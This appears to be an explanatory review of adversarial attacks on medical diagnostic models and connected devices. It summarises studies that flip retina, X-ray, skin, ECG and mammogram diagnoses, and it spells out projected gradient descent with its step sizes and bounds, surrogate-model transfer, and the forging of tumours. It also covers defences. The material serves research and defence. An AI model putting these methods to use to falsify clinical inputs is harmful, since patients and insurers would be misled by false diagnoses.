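# Adversarial manipulation of medical machine learning and the cybersecurity of connected clinical devices

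## How a medical prediction is made and where it can be tampered with

Medical machine learning uses computer models trained on past cases to read scans and heart tracings, forecast blood sugar or warn that a patient is getting worse. Adversarial manipulation means altering something such a model depends on so that it gives a wrong answer. It overlaps with the cybersecurity of connected medical devices, which are used for diagnosis or treatment and exchange data over Bluetooth, a hospital network or the internet. Many models take their input from these devices, and some send their output to one. An attacker can therefore harm a patient through the model or the equipment around it, sometimes by disabling the equipment without attacking the model.

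The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, keeps a public list of those that use artificial intelligence. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026, including 1,230 for radiology and 154 for the heart and circulation. Reuters used an older figure, 1,357, in February 2026, and Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reached the same figure by counting clearances up to 5 December 2025. The FDA has since updated the list, on 16 June and 4 September according to *CDRH New* (2026), its log of changes to its device pages, so the higher count is the current one.

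The count is also probably too low. The FDA has cautioned that the list is not exhaustive, and it leaves a newly authorised device for a later update if it has not yet published the decision summary. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) also points out that the agency regulates only some of the AI in health care as medical devices. Chatbots that patients consult and software that writes up a doctor's notes mostly fall outside the count, and Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI.

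The performance of these devices in use has rarely been measured, which matters as much for security as how many there are. A hospital that does not know a tool's normal error rate will have trouble noticing when somebody has raised it. Of the 1,357 devices in Lunde's review, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial and 3 had an evaluation on outcomes such as death or readmission. ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices and now has an FDA contract to track the AI-enabled ones in hospitals, reports that hospitals lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools work as intended.

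### Training, prediction and scores

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides predictive machine learning into a training stage and a deployment stage. During training, developers give an algorithm many past cases with the right answers attached, such as photographs of moles that pathologists have labelled malignant or benign. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that turn an input into an output, until the errors on those cases are small. In deployment, the model predicts the answers for new cases. The task is called classification if the answer is one of a fixed set of classes, and regression if it is a quantity, such as blood glucose in half an hour.

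A classifier usually computes a score for each class, often called its confidence, and the software compares the score with a threshold to assign a label. A score of 0.92 for "malignant" does not necessarily mean a 92% chance of cancer. A high score also does not show that the input is genuine, because the score and label come from the same calculation and an altered input can change both.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a classifier separates sick from healthy. It equals the chance that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. For example, a model might score three melanomas at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless moles at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds two of the three melanomas and raises one false alarm. The AUROC instead compares every melanoma with every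 harmless mole, which makes nine pairs. The melanoma scores higher in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. If the scores were random, the melanoma would score higher in about half the pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.5.

Now let an attacker alter all six photographs so that the melanomas score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the harmless moles 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. No pair comes out right and the AUROC is 0. At the same threshold the model clears every patient who has cancer and flags every patient who does not, where a coin would have got about half of them right. Moving the threshold is no help, because any setting low enough to catch one melanoma also flags all three harmless moles. Random noise tends to drag a model towards 0.5. To reach 0, the changes have to follow the true class of each case, down for the sick and up for the healthy, and that is why a figure near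 0 in a laboratory study is a sign of control over the model and not merely of damage to it. (Someone who knew of the attack could reverse every answer and have a perfect test. The clinic does not know.)

The AUROC measures a model's performance across a group of patients, so an attack on one patient barely changes it. A test set of 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients contains a million pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and each sick patient appears in only 1,000 of them. An attacker who reverses one sick patient's diagnosis therefore lowers the AUROC by at most 0.001.

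### From the patient to the treatment

Several pieces of equipment carry data to a medical model and deliver its prediction. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) traces this path for a person with diabetes, using the layout of a commercial FDA-authorised app. A glucose monitor measures the patient's blood sugar at regular intervals and sends each reading over Bluetooth to a phone. The app sends the readings over the internet to a cloud server, which stores them and runs a model that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from recent readings, insulin doses, meals and carbohydrates. The app then shows a recommended insulin dose or sends it straight to a pump on the patient's body. A hospital scan similarly travels from the scanner over the hospital network to the archive (the PACS, which stores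 and distributes scans), then to a model and a radiologist's screen.

| Link in the chain | What an attacker could change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | What there is to measure or report, such as a mark on the skin beside a mole or a false meal entry in a diabetes app | Contact with the patient, or being the patient |
| Sensor | The reading at its source, through the firmware (the device's built-in software) or electromagnetic interference | The device itself, a way into its software, or a position close by |
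| Communication link | The reading on its way | Radio range for Bluetooth; a machine on the route for network traffic |
| Stored record | The saved scan, tracing or history, for everybody who opens it afterwards | A staff account, or a compromised computer that can reach the archive |
| Model | Its parameters, its code or the data it learns from | The developer's systems, a software supplier, or the server that runs the model |
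| Displayed result | The label or number on the screen, while the model's own output stays correct | The phone or workstation |
| Action | The clinician's instruction, or the command to a pump | The ordering system, the pump, or the connection to it |

The entries for the sensor and the communication link are based on known weaknesses. Elnawawy and colleagues cite earlier research on firmware flaws in commercial glucose meters, on readings distorted by electromagnetic radiation, and on Bluetooth flaws that let a machine between two devices alter their messages. Their scenario assumes that the insulin pump and cloud server are secure. The attacker can still cause a wrong dose, because the model works correctly but receives a false reading.

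The same team argue that testing each device by itself gives the wrong ranking of risks. Suppose a flaw in a glucose meter lets an outsider write false readings, while a flaw in a phone only lets an outsider read data. Assessed separately, the phone's flaw looks less serious, but it can expose the meal times and recent insulin doses that an attacker needs to invent readings that are physiologically possible and that the model will accept. The app's maker cannot easily foresee such combinations, because the phone, watch, meter and pump may each come from a different manufacturer and every patient may own a different set.

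The harm a wrong prediction causes depends a lot on who or what acts on it. Unlike a pump, a clinician who sees an odd result can repeat the test. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a similar scale for generative AI devices, from those that only inform, for example with a risk score, to those that act on their own, for example by prescribing a drug. But human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Elnawawy and colleagues note that physiological data vary widely even among patients with the same condition, that clinicians use some devices only for rare procedures or emergencies, and that patients at home have nobody checking. They class a wrong prediction as potentially fatal when the device is used in an emergency and no expert has time to question it, as with a system that monitors the nerves during spinal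 surgery.

### Names for the attacks

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model at prediction time. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. The attacker computes the perturbation from the model's responses, and it is usually too small for people to notice. For example, an attacker might retouch a photograph of a melanoma so that a skin-lesion model labels it benign.

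A poisoning attack happens earlier and alters the data the model learns from. An attacker who controls a hospital's shared vital-signs sensor for months could corrupt many patients' records, and a model later trained on those records would also make errors for patients whose data the attacker never altered. In a backdoor, one form of poisoning, the attacker trains the model to respond to a chosen pattern. A chest X-ray model might then classify any image with a certain small mark in the corner as healthy but perform normally on all others. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the later input.

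To see how relevant such attacks are to real products, Elnawawy and colleagues picked 20 devices from the 521 then on the FDA's list and searched the research literature for attacks on the type of algorithm each one used. They found attacks at prediction time for most of the algorithms and attacks on training for a few. They judge prediction-time attacks easier to carry out because they require fewer altered inputs. The team did not attack any of the 20 products. For some, the manufacturer had not disclosed the algorithm, so the team inferred it from the device's task. A published attack on a type of algorithm is a reason to investigate a device that uses it, but does not prove that the device is vulnerable.

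Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, as would an engineer at the manufacturer or anyone who downloads a fully published diagnostic model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, like a clinic that uploads images to a commercial reading service. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and explain that researchers study white-box attacks chiefly to test a system against the worst case. A successful white-box attack in a laboratory is therefore good evidence that a model is fragile, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could fool a closed commercial product.

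### What the attacker breaks, and what happens to the patient

Security specialists sort attacks by the property they violate. Confidentiality, which specialists in attacks on machine learning tend to call "privacy", means that only authorized people can see information. An attacker violates it by stealing patient files, or by querying a model until its answers reveal that a named person's record was in the training data of an HIV study. Integrity means that data and functions are unaltered, and an attacker violates it by falsifying a glucose reading. Availability means that people can use data and functions when they need them. Ransomware, malicious software that locks systems until the victim pays, violates it when doctors can't open the scan archive. Attackers can also make a model less available by sending inputs that take so much time or energy to process that other users have to wait.

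Tampering can affect a patient in three ways. A model can make a wrong prediction while every machine works as its makers intended, so a radiologist reads "no nodule" when the patient has a tumour. A device can malfunction, for example when a pump delivers insulin nobody ordered, and the system may contain no model at all. A service can also stop, leaving a stroke team unable to open stored scans even if they are all accurate. Such outages are one reason to treat cybersecurity as part of patient safety.

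Staff notice within minutes when a service stops, but they may never recognise a wrong prediction as the result of an attack, because models and devices also go wrong on their own. Reuters examined reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the device's first three years or so on the market, before its maker added machine learning. Afterwards it received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and according to the reports at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Nobody alleges an attack. The present owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link to the AI, and such reports are not meant to establish causes. If investigators cannot tell from the records whether the software contributed to an injury,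 they are even less likely to discover from them that somebody tampered with its input.

### Who would do it

A fraudster, such as a clinic that bills for unnecessary procedures, wants a false diagnosis that looks genuine, and often supplies the input. An extortionist gets money by stopping a hospital's work or threatening to publish its records. A state might want to disrupt an adversary's hospitals in a conflict, or to collect health data on its officials. An insider, such as an employee with a grudge, already has the account or room key that the others must first obtain. Someone targeting one patient, like the attacker in the insulin scenario, needs to reach only that person's meter or phone, which may be in a home with no security staff.

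## Small input changes that reverse a diagnosis

A clinic that sends its own images to a diagnostic model can carry out an evasion attack without breaking into any system. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2019), first posted as a preprint in April 2018, demonstrated such attacks in the laboratory on three kinds of medical image. In March 2019, three of its four authors published a *Science* article with lawyers and policy researchers, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), on what such attacks might mean for health care.

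### Three diagnostic models

The preprint's three tasks were among the best-known successes of medical deep learning. One model classified photographs of the retina by whether they showed diabetic retinopathy (damage from diabetes to the blood vessels at the back of the eye) serious enough for referral. Another checked chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The third distinguished melanomas from benign moles in magnified photographs of the skin.

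All three models were versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, and none was a commercial product. The team started with a copy already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images. The initial training, called pretraining, saves time and often improves accuracy, but it can also make separately built models resemble each other, which helps an attacker. On test images not used in training, the models were right 87.6% to 94.9% of the time.

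### Projected gradient descent

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the model's parameters to make the errors smaller. Projected gradient descent, the team's main method of attack, holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the error larger. It works in rounds:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right answer.
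2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel whether a slightly higher value would raise the loss or lower it.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed amount, the step size, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Compare the result with the original image. If a pixel has moved further than the bound, the largest change allowed, set it back to the bound.
5. Start again from the altered image, and stop after a set number of rounds.

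With x for the current image, α for the step size, ε for the bound and L for the loss, one round is

new x = clip_ε( x + α · sign(∇L) )

where "clip" stands for the fourth step, the "projection" in the method's name.

The step size and the bound are easy to confuse. Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 rounds with a bound of 0.02, but their printed formula uses the same symbol for both quantities, and they do not report a separate step size. In a later study that used the method, *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) gave separate values. They used a step of 0.01, a bound of 0.02 and 20 rounds, on pixel values from -1 to 1. Suppose the attack is brightening a pixel that starts at 0.30. The first two steps take it to 0.31 and 0.32. The third would take it to 0.33, so the method sets it back to 0.32. The bound thus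 limits each pixel's change to a hundredth of the distance between black and white. Without it, 20 steps in the same direction would carry this pixel to 0.50, and anyone could see the damage.

Small changes to an image can reverse a diagnosis because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of an image's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or -0.01, adds up the results to get a score, and converts the score to a probability of disease with the formula 1/(1 + e^(-score)). An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change adds only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, but all 10,000 together add 2. A score of -1 becomes +1, and the probability of disease rises from 27% to 73%.

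Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.02 instead of 2. Bortsova and colleagues checked this on real networks. In one test, a perturbation bounded by 0.02 lowered a retina model's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44. When they shuffled its values among the pixels, the AUROC was 0.85.

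According to Finlayson and colleagues, researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to the linear pieces of deep networks. So although a deep network is much more complicated than a weighted sum, it behaves rather like one over a very short distance. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack recomputes it in every round. The fast gradient sign method is quicker because it computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full amount the bound allows.

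Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that such a perturbation has almost no chance of occurring by accident. A model's vulnerability to attack is therefore a poor guide to its ordinary reliability, and even a very accurate model can be very easy to attack.

### Patches, transfer and the results

The team also tried an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that covers part of the image. With projected gradient descent, an attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each image, but the same patch works on any image because the attacker optimises it over the whole training set while varying its position and rotation. In principle, an attacker could print the patch and put it in front of the camera, so the first recorded version of the image would already contain the attack.

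For the white-box attacks, the team computed the change on the victim model. For the black-box attacks, they trained a second model with the same architecture, called a surrogate. They computed the change on the surrogate and gave the altered image to the victim, so the attack works only if the change transfers between the models. The table gives the victim's accuracy, with its AUROC in brackets.

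| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| Projected gradient descent, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| Projected gradient descent, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |
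| Patch cut from a natural image | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack reversed every answer in all three test sets. The models' average confidence rose from 90–96% on the unaltered images to 100% for the wrong answers on the altered ones, so a clinic that sent only low-confidence results to a doctor would have caught none of the errors.

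The last row is a control. A patch might work simply because it hides part of the lesson the model needs, or because it pastes in some real disease. To test this, the team cut patches from the images that the model had classified most confidently as the class they were aiming for. These did some damage, but accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so most of the adversarial patch's effect comes from the computed pattern. (The X-ray model managed 92.1% with an AUROC close to guessing, which can happen when most of the test images belong to one class.)

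The black-box attacks worked nearly as well as those with inside access, but they were built on a copy that shared the victim model's architecture, pretraining and source of data. The results may therefore overstate how well an outsider could do. The team also relied on their own judgement that nobody could see the perturbations, and reported no test with clinicians.

### Fitting the attack to clinical data

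An electrocardiogram is a smooth curve, but projected gradient descent tends to push neighbouring points up or down by fixed amounts, leaving small square steps that no heart produces. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to avoid these steps. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

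Their method smooths the perturbation by replacing each point with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using five different widths. Smoothing a finished perturbation might remove the features that fool the model, so the team put the smoothing inside the attack and, in each round, looked for the change that would raise the loss most after smoothing. They ran 40 rounds with a step of 1 and a bound of 10, both in the units of the signal.

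Researchers attacked a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms. They used 8,528 recordings from a single pair of electrodes, the kind of signal a smartwatch records, and kept a tenth of them for testing. The network classified about 88% of these correctly. The researchers aimed to make it label atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, as "normal", and give every other recording a wrong label. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly.

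Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, looked at 250 pairs of original and altered traces. On average, they judged that both traces showed the same diagnosis in 246.5 of the pairs. In a harder test, they had to pick out the altered trace in each of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time for the ordinary attack and 62% for the smoothed one, where guessing would give 50%. The team slightly exaggerate in calling the smoothed traces indistinguishable from real ones, but a doctor who sees only the altered trace would find the change much harder to detect than the clinicians did.

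A second ECG attack, *ECGadv* (2019), suggests why doctors and models disagree. Three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same label as its original. They were reading the spacing between the peaks, and most of the changes fell in the valleys, where the cardiologists took them for instrument noise. Han and colleagues likewise think people are harder to fool because they rely on coarse features that a small perturbation hardly changes.

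The smoothed attack was white-box, and the Medical Xpress report *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) adds that the researchers thought a hacker would find it difficult to repeat with data from a real device. But when the team added random noise to one of the altered traces 1,000 times and smoothed the results, the network misread all 1,000, so a little interference between the sensor and the model would not necessarily undo an attack.

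#### Changing what the image shows

An attacker can also add or remove signs of disease in an image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained image generators to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and remove it from mammograms of women with breast cancer. They started with 4,346 images from 1,284 patients in Pittsburgh and built a detection model with an AUROC of 0.82. The model classified 363 test images correctly, but after the alterations it gave the opposite answer on 251 of them (69.1%).

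That average combines a 95.5% success rate for removing a cancer (42 of 44 images) with a 65.5% rate for inserting one (209 of 319). The attack was more reliable at removing cancers, which could delay a woman's treatment, but that rate comes from only 44 images.

If the forger has removed the tumour from the picture, "no cancer" is a reasonable reading of what is left, so the model arguably made no mistake. Zhou and colleagues scored the model's readings of the altered images against the diagnoses the images were meant to suggest, and the AUROC was 0.94, higher than on real mammograms. Making the model more resistant to faint noise would do little about this, because the problem is in the images it receives.

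For the same reason, a human check offers less protection. Zhou and colleagues argue that a radiologist could catch an ordinary adversarial example quite easily, because the tumour is still visible and contradicts the model's answer. They asked five breast radiologists to sort real mammograms from altered ones, and the radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The team then showed them 100 examples of real and altered images side by side. Two of the five got better at spotting fakes, but the least experienced one fell from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved also became worse at recognising genuine images, correctly identifying 49% of them, down from 65%. The radiologists only had to say whether an image was real, so the study doesn't show how often they would have missed the cancer.

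#### Text-guided changes to X-rays

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that falls between adding faint noise and forging a tumour. It uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions, to redraw an existing X-ray from the description "chest X-ray image of t pathology", where t is an invented word with no fixed meaning. The attack leaves both the image generator and the diagnostic model unchanged and adjusts only the computer's internal representation of the description, until the diagnostic model misdiagnoses the redrawn X-ray. Every change passes through a generator that has learned what images look like, so the result has less of the grainy noise that pixel-by-pixel attacks leave.

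For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack lowered the AUROC of three models from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. For many diseases at once, it lowered the AUROC from about 0.8 to 0.44–0.49. Most of the lowered scores are close to 0.5, the score for guessing, so the models had become useless, but the attacker did not control them the way Finlayson and colleagues did.

Pal and colleagues report that their method beat projected gradient descent on all the models. That result probably depends on how strong they made the projected gradient descent attack. In their comparison, it lowered a ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas in the 2018 preprint it lowered the AUROC of the ResNet-50 models to 0.

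A clinician gave the same reading before and after the attack for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease ones. In the other 26.2% of multi-disease images, the attack may have changed which disease the X-ray appears to show, so a different answer from the model is not clearly an error. The team say more radiologists should repeat the assessment. They also did not test whether the altered images fool models other than the ones they attacked, so their result is little evidence of what an attacker without access to the model could do.

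### Who would gain from a false diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues were mostly worried about people manipulating models for money. Their main example is a dermatologist whom insurers pay for each procedure. A dermatologist in Florida had been sentenced to 22 years in prison for performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might respond to such cases by requiring a model to classify a mole as malignant before it pays for the removal. A dishonest doctor could then add perturbations only to photographs of borderline moles, to make the model classify them as malignant when a human reviewer could not prove the diagnosis wrong.

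An insurer may instead want fewer positive diagnoses. If it had to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could perturb the mildly positive images and pay for fewer operations. If regulators accept a model's measurements as proof that a treatment works, a drug company has a motive to alter its post-treatment scans so that the tumours seem to have shrunk. It could even publish the altered scans, since an outside expert would see nothing odd. The preprint cites an estimate that a new cancer drug earns a median of $1.67 billion within about four years of approval.

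Some cases are harder to condemn. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid painkiller that an insurer's risk model will refuse. The doctor might know that certain phrases in the notes get a prescription approved. Finlayson and colleagues also mention real advice from the Endocrine Society, a professional body, which told doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity because insurers tend to reject that combination. It advised them to bill instead for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, so every code on the claim is still true.

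The preprint gives several reasons to think medicine unusually exposed:

- Specialists often disagree about the right diagnosis, so an attacker can hide in the doubtful cases.
- Hospitals take scans in standard positions and exposures. An attack on a self-driving car has to survive changes of light and angle, and an attack on an X-ray does not.
- Most published medical models adapt one of a few pretrained networks, which should help attacks transfer.
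- Hospitals are slow to replace software. As late as 2013, most still used a set of diagnosis codes from 1978.

The first two reasons are stronger because they hold for nearly any medical image, while the third depends on which products a hospital buys.

### Why not simply swap the image?

Anyone who can alter a file can usually replace it, which takes no mathematics. For example, a dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to start with this kind of substitution and to turn to adversarial examples only after insurers begin to check which patient an image shows.

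Such checks are feasible because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search its files for a melanoma it has already paid for. A perturbed photograph passes both checks because it still shows the right patient's skin. In a hospital, a radiologist can make a similar check. Zhou and colleagues note that the patient's history and previous scans would quickly reveal that an image belonged to someone else.

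Faint noise is therefore worth using only when someone checks that the image belongs to the patient, and either nobody competent reads it for the disease or the case is so doubtful that a second reading would not settle it. These conditions hold for an automated insurance check, but mostly not in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan. An attacker there would do better to alter the anatomy shown in the image.

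### What an outsider's attack loses

A doctor committing fraud controls the image but probably has no copy of the insurer's model, so an attack developed on a substitute model has to transfer to the insurer's. Bortsova and colleagues tested how much the resemblance between the two models matters, using retina photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. Their attacker could not send trial images to the target model. The table shows the AUROC of pretrained target models after an attack with a perturbation bound of 0.02, when both models were trained on the same data.

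| Attacker's surrogate model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained, different architecture | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not pretrained, same architecture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Not pretrained, different architecture | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The 0.00 comes from nearly the same setup as the preprint's black-box attack on retina images, which had nearly the same result. Without shared pretraining, the target keeps most of its performance. The attack on lymph-node images was much weaker, even with a close copy of the target model. Pretraining had not improved the lymph-node models, and the attack transferred better between those trained without it.

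The attack was also weaker when the surrogate and the target were trained on different data. For retina models without pretraining, the attack lowered the target's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.44 when the surrogate was trained on the target's own data, but only to 0.56 when it was trained on other patients from the same collection, and to 0.75 when it was trained on half as many of those other patients. Real hospitals differ from each other more than two halves of one collection do, so an outsider's attack would probably be weaker still.

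Keeping training data private does not by itself protect a model from attack. Bortsova and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained retina model on a small set of images that the attacker never saw. Adversarial images made with a pretrained surrogate of the same architecture still lowered the model's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.13. A manufacturer that fine-tunes a standard network on its own private data may therefore be more exposed than it thinks.

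Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical models may not be very easy to attack from outside, because perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect. Even a perturbation of 0.02 was faintly visible on chest X-rays. Their results are less reassuring for a service that lets customers upload unlimited images, since an attacker could use its answers to improve the attack.

### Attack or workaround?

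Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to the word "attack". Workers who depend on an automated system soon learn to adjust what they enter to get sensible answers from it. He cites welfare caseworkers in Ontario who learned to enter clients' details so as to produce the decisions they thought the law required. In a laboratory, the researcher knows the right answer and can tell a workaround, which corrects a model's error, from an adversarial example, which causes one. In a clinic, where the right answer may be unknown, both look to an observer like somebody changing the input to get a different output.

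Slee also thinks that the *Science* article takes the insurer's side by treating doctors as the likely attackers. Its suggested remedy, taking a digital fingerprint of each image when it is captured, would stop workarounds as well as fraud and leave doctors less room for judgement. He is equally critical of putting the problem off, because hospitals would then buy these systems without considering the cost of policing them.

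Slee's objection is convincing for the opioid prescription and the billing codes, where the doctor is choosing among true statements that another doctor could read and disagree with. It is much weaker for computed noise, because a perturbation contains no information about the patient and works equally well whether the doctor is right or wrong. The perturbation also leaves a falsified image in the record, which may mislead the next model that analyzes it. Slee is right that the *Science* article contains little about insurers as attackers, but the earlier preprint does describe one.

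### The record of real-world use

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context". The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of the authors worked, made a similar remark about adversarial examples in general. The later studies report no cases either. Zhou and colleagues discuss attacks on clinical systems as a possibility, and in August 2026 Pal and colleagues still described malicious use as theoretical. Every successful attack described above took place in a laboratory, on a research model. None of these papers is a systematic search for incidents, so they show only that their authors could cite no confirmed attack on a clinical model in use.

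One likely reason is that simpler methods of fraud still work, such as entering a different billing code, which doesn't require computing a gradient. Finlayson and colleagues estimate medical fraud in the United States at $250 billion a year, and describe how providers routinely bill for a more expensive service than they performed or exaggerate how long anaesthesia lasted.

Alternatively, attacks may have happened without anyone recognising them. A successful attack leaves a normal-looking image and a high-confidence result from the model, and in a borderline case even a second specialist might agree with the false result. To prove tampering, an investigator would need the original image from the camera or scanner, but if the attacker had put a patch on the lens, that image would also contain the attack.

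## Whether diagnostic models can be defended

Developers have three main defences against evasion attacks. Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool, and detection screens out suspicious inputs before anyone acts on the result. Randomised smoothing is the only one of the three that comes with a proof, which shows that changes to an input below a certain size cannot alter the model's output. The changes it covers are much smaller than those used in attacks on medical images.

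### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single formula:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, δ the perturbation, S the set of perturbations the attacker may use, L the loss and E the average over all images. The attack, which is the inner part, searches for the allowed perturbation that makes the loss largest, and training, the outer part, searches for parameters that keep this worst loss small. In practice, training involves running projected gradient descent against the current model, adjusting the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeating. With seven rounds of attack per image, each training step takes about eight gradient computations instead of one.

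Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of everyday things. An ordinarily trained network classified 95.2% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 87.3% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-round white-box attack, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the network and could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

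The defended network did much better against an outside attacker. It was still 86.0% accurate when the team computed the perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy of the network. This is encouraging for closed commercial products, but accuracy fell to 64.2% when the attacker's copy had also been adversarially trained.

If the loss were small for every perturbation in S, no allowed attack could succeed. But projected gradient descent finds a large loss without proving that it is the largest. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that one can usually say only that a specific attack failed to find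 a harmful change.

The protection also depends on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with large perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, it learned to handle those images but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. A network trained on handwritten digits lost accuracy sharply when the perturbations were slightly larger than those used in training. Forging a tumour changes a scan by far more than any such perturbation limit allows.

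### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces one prediction with a vote. The software makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against, so it drowns them out. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than a certain length, the certified radius R, can change the result of the vote:

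R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the winning class's share of the vote and p_B is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. With only two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and the winning class gets 90% of the vote, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

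The proof works by finding the worst possible model. A perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies by its own length, and the most votes change if the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The winner's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − length/σ). For the example above, a perturbation of length 0.2 could cut the 90% vote to 68% at worst, and one of length 0.32 could cut it to 50%, where the answer might change.

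A perturbation's length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many tiny changes add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every one by 0.02, the length is 0.02 × √150,528, or about 7.8, which is 24 times the certified radius of 0.32, assuming that both figures use a pixel scale from 0 to 1. On the scale from -1 to 1 that Bortsova and colleagues used, a change of 0.02 is half as large, but the length is still 12 times the radius. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about a fifth of one brightness level.

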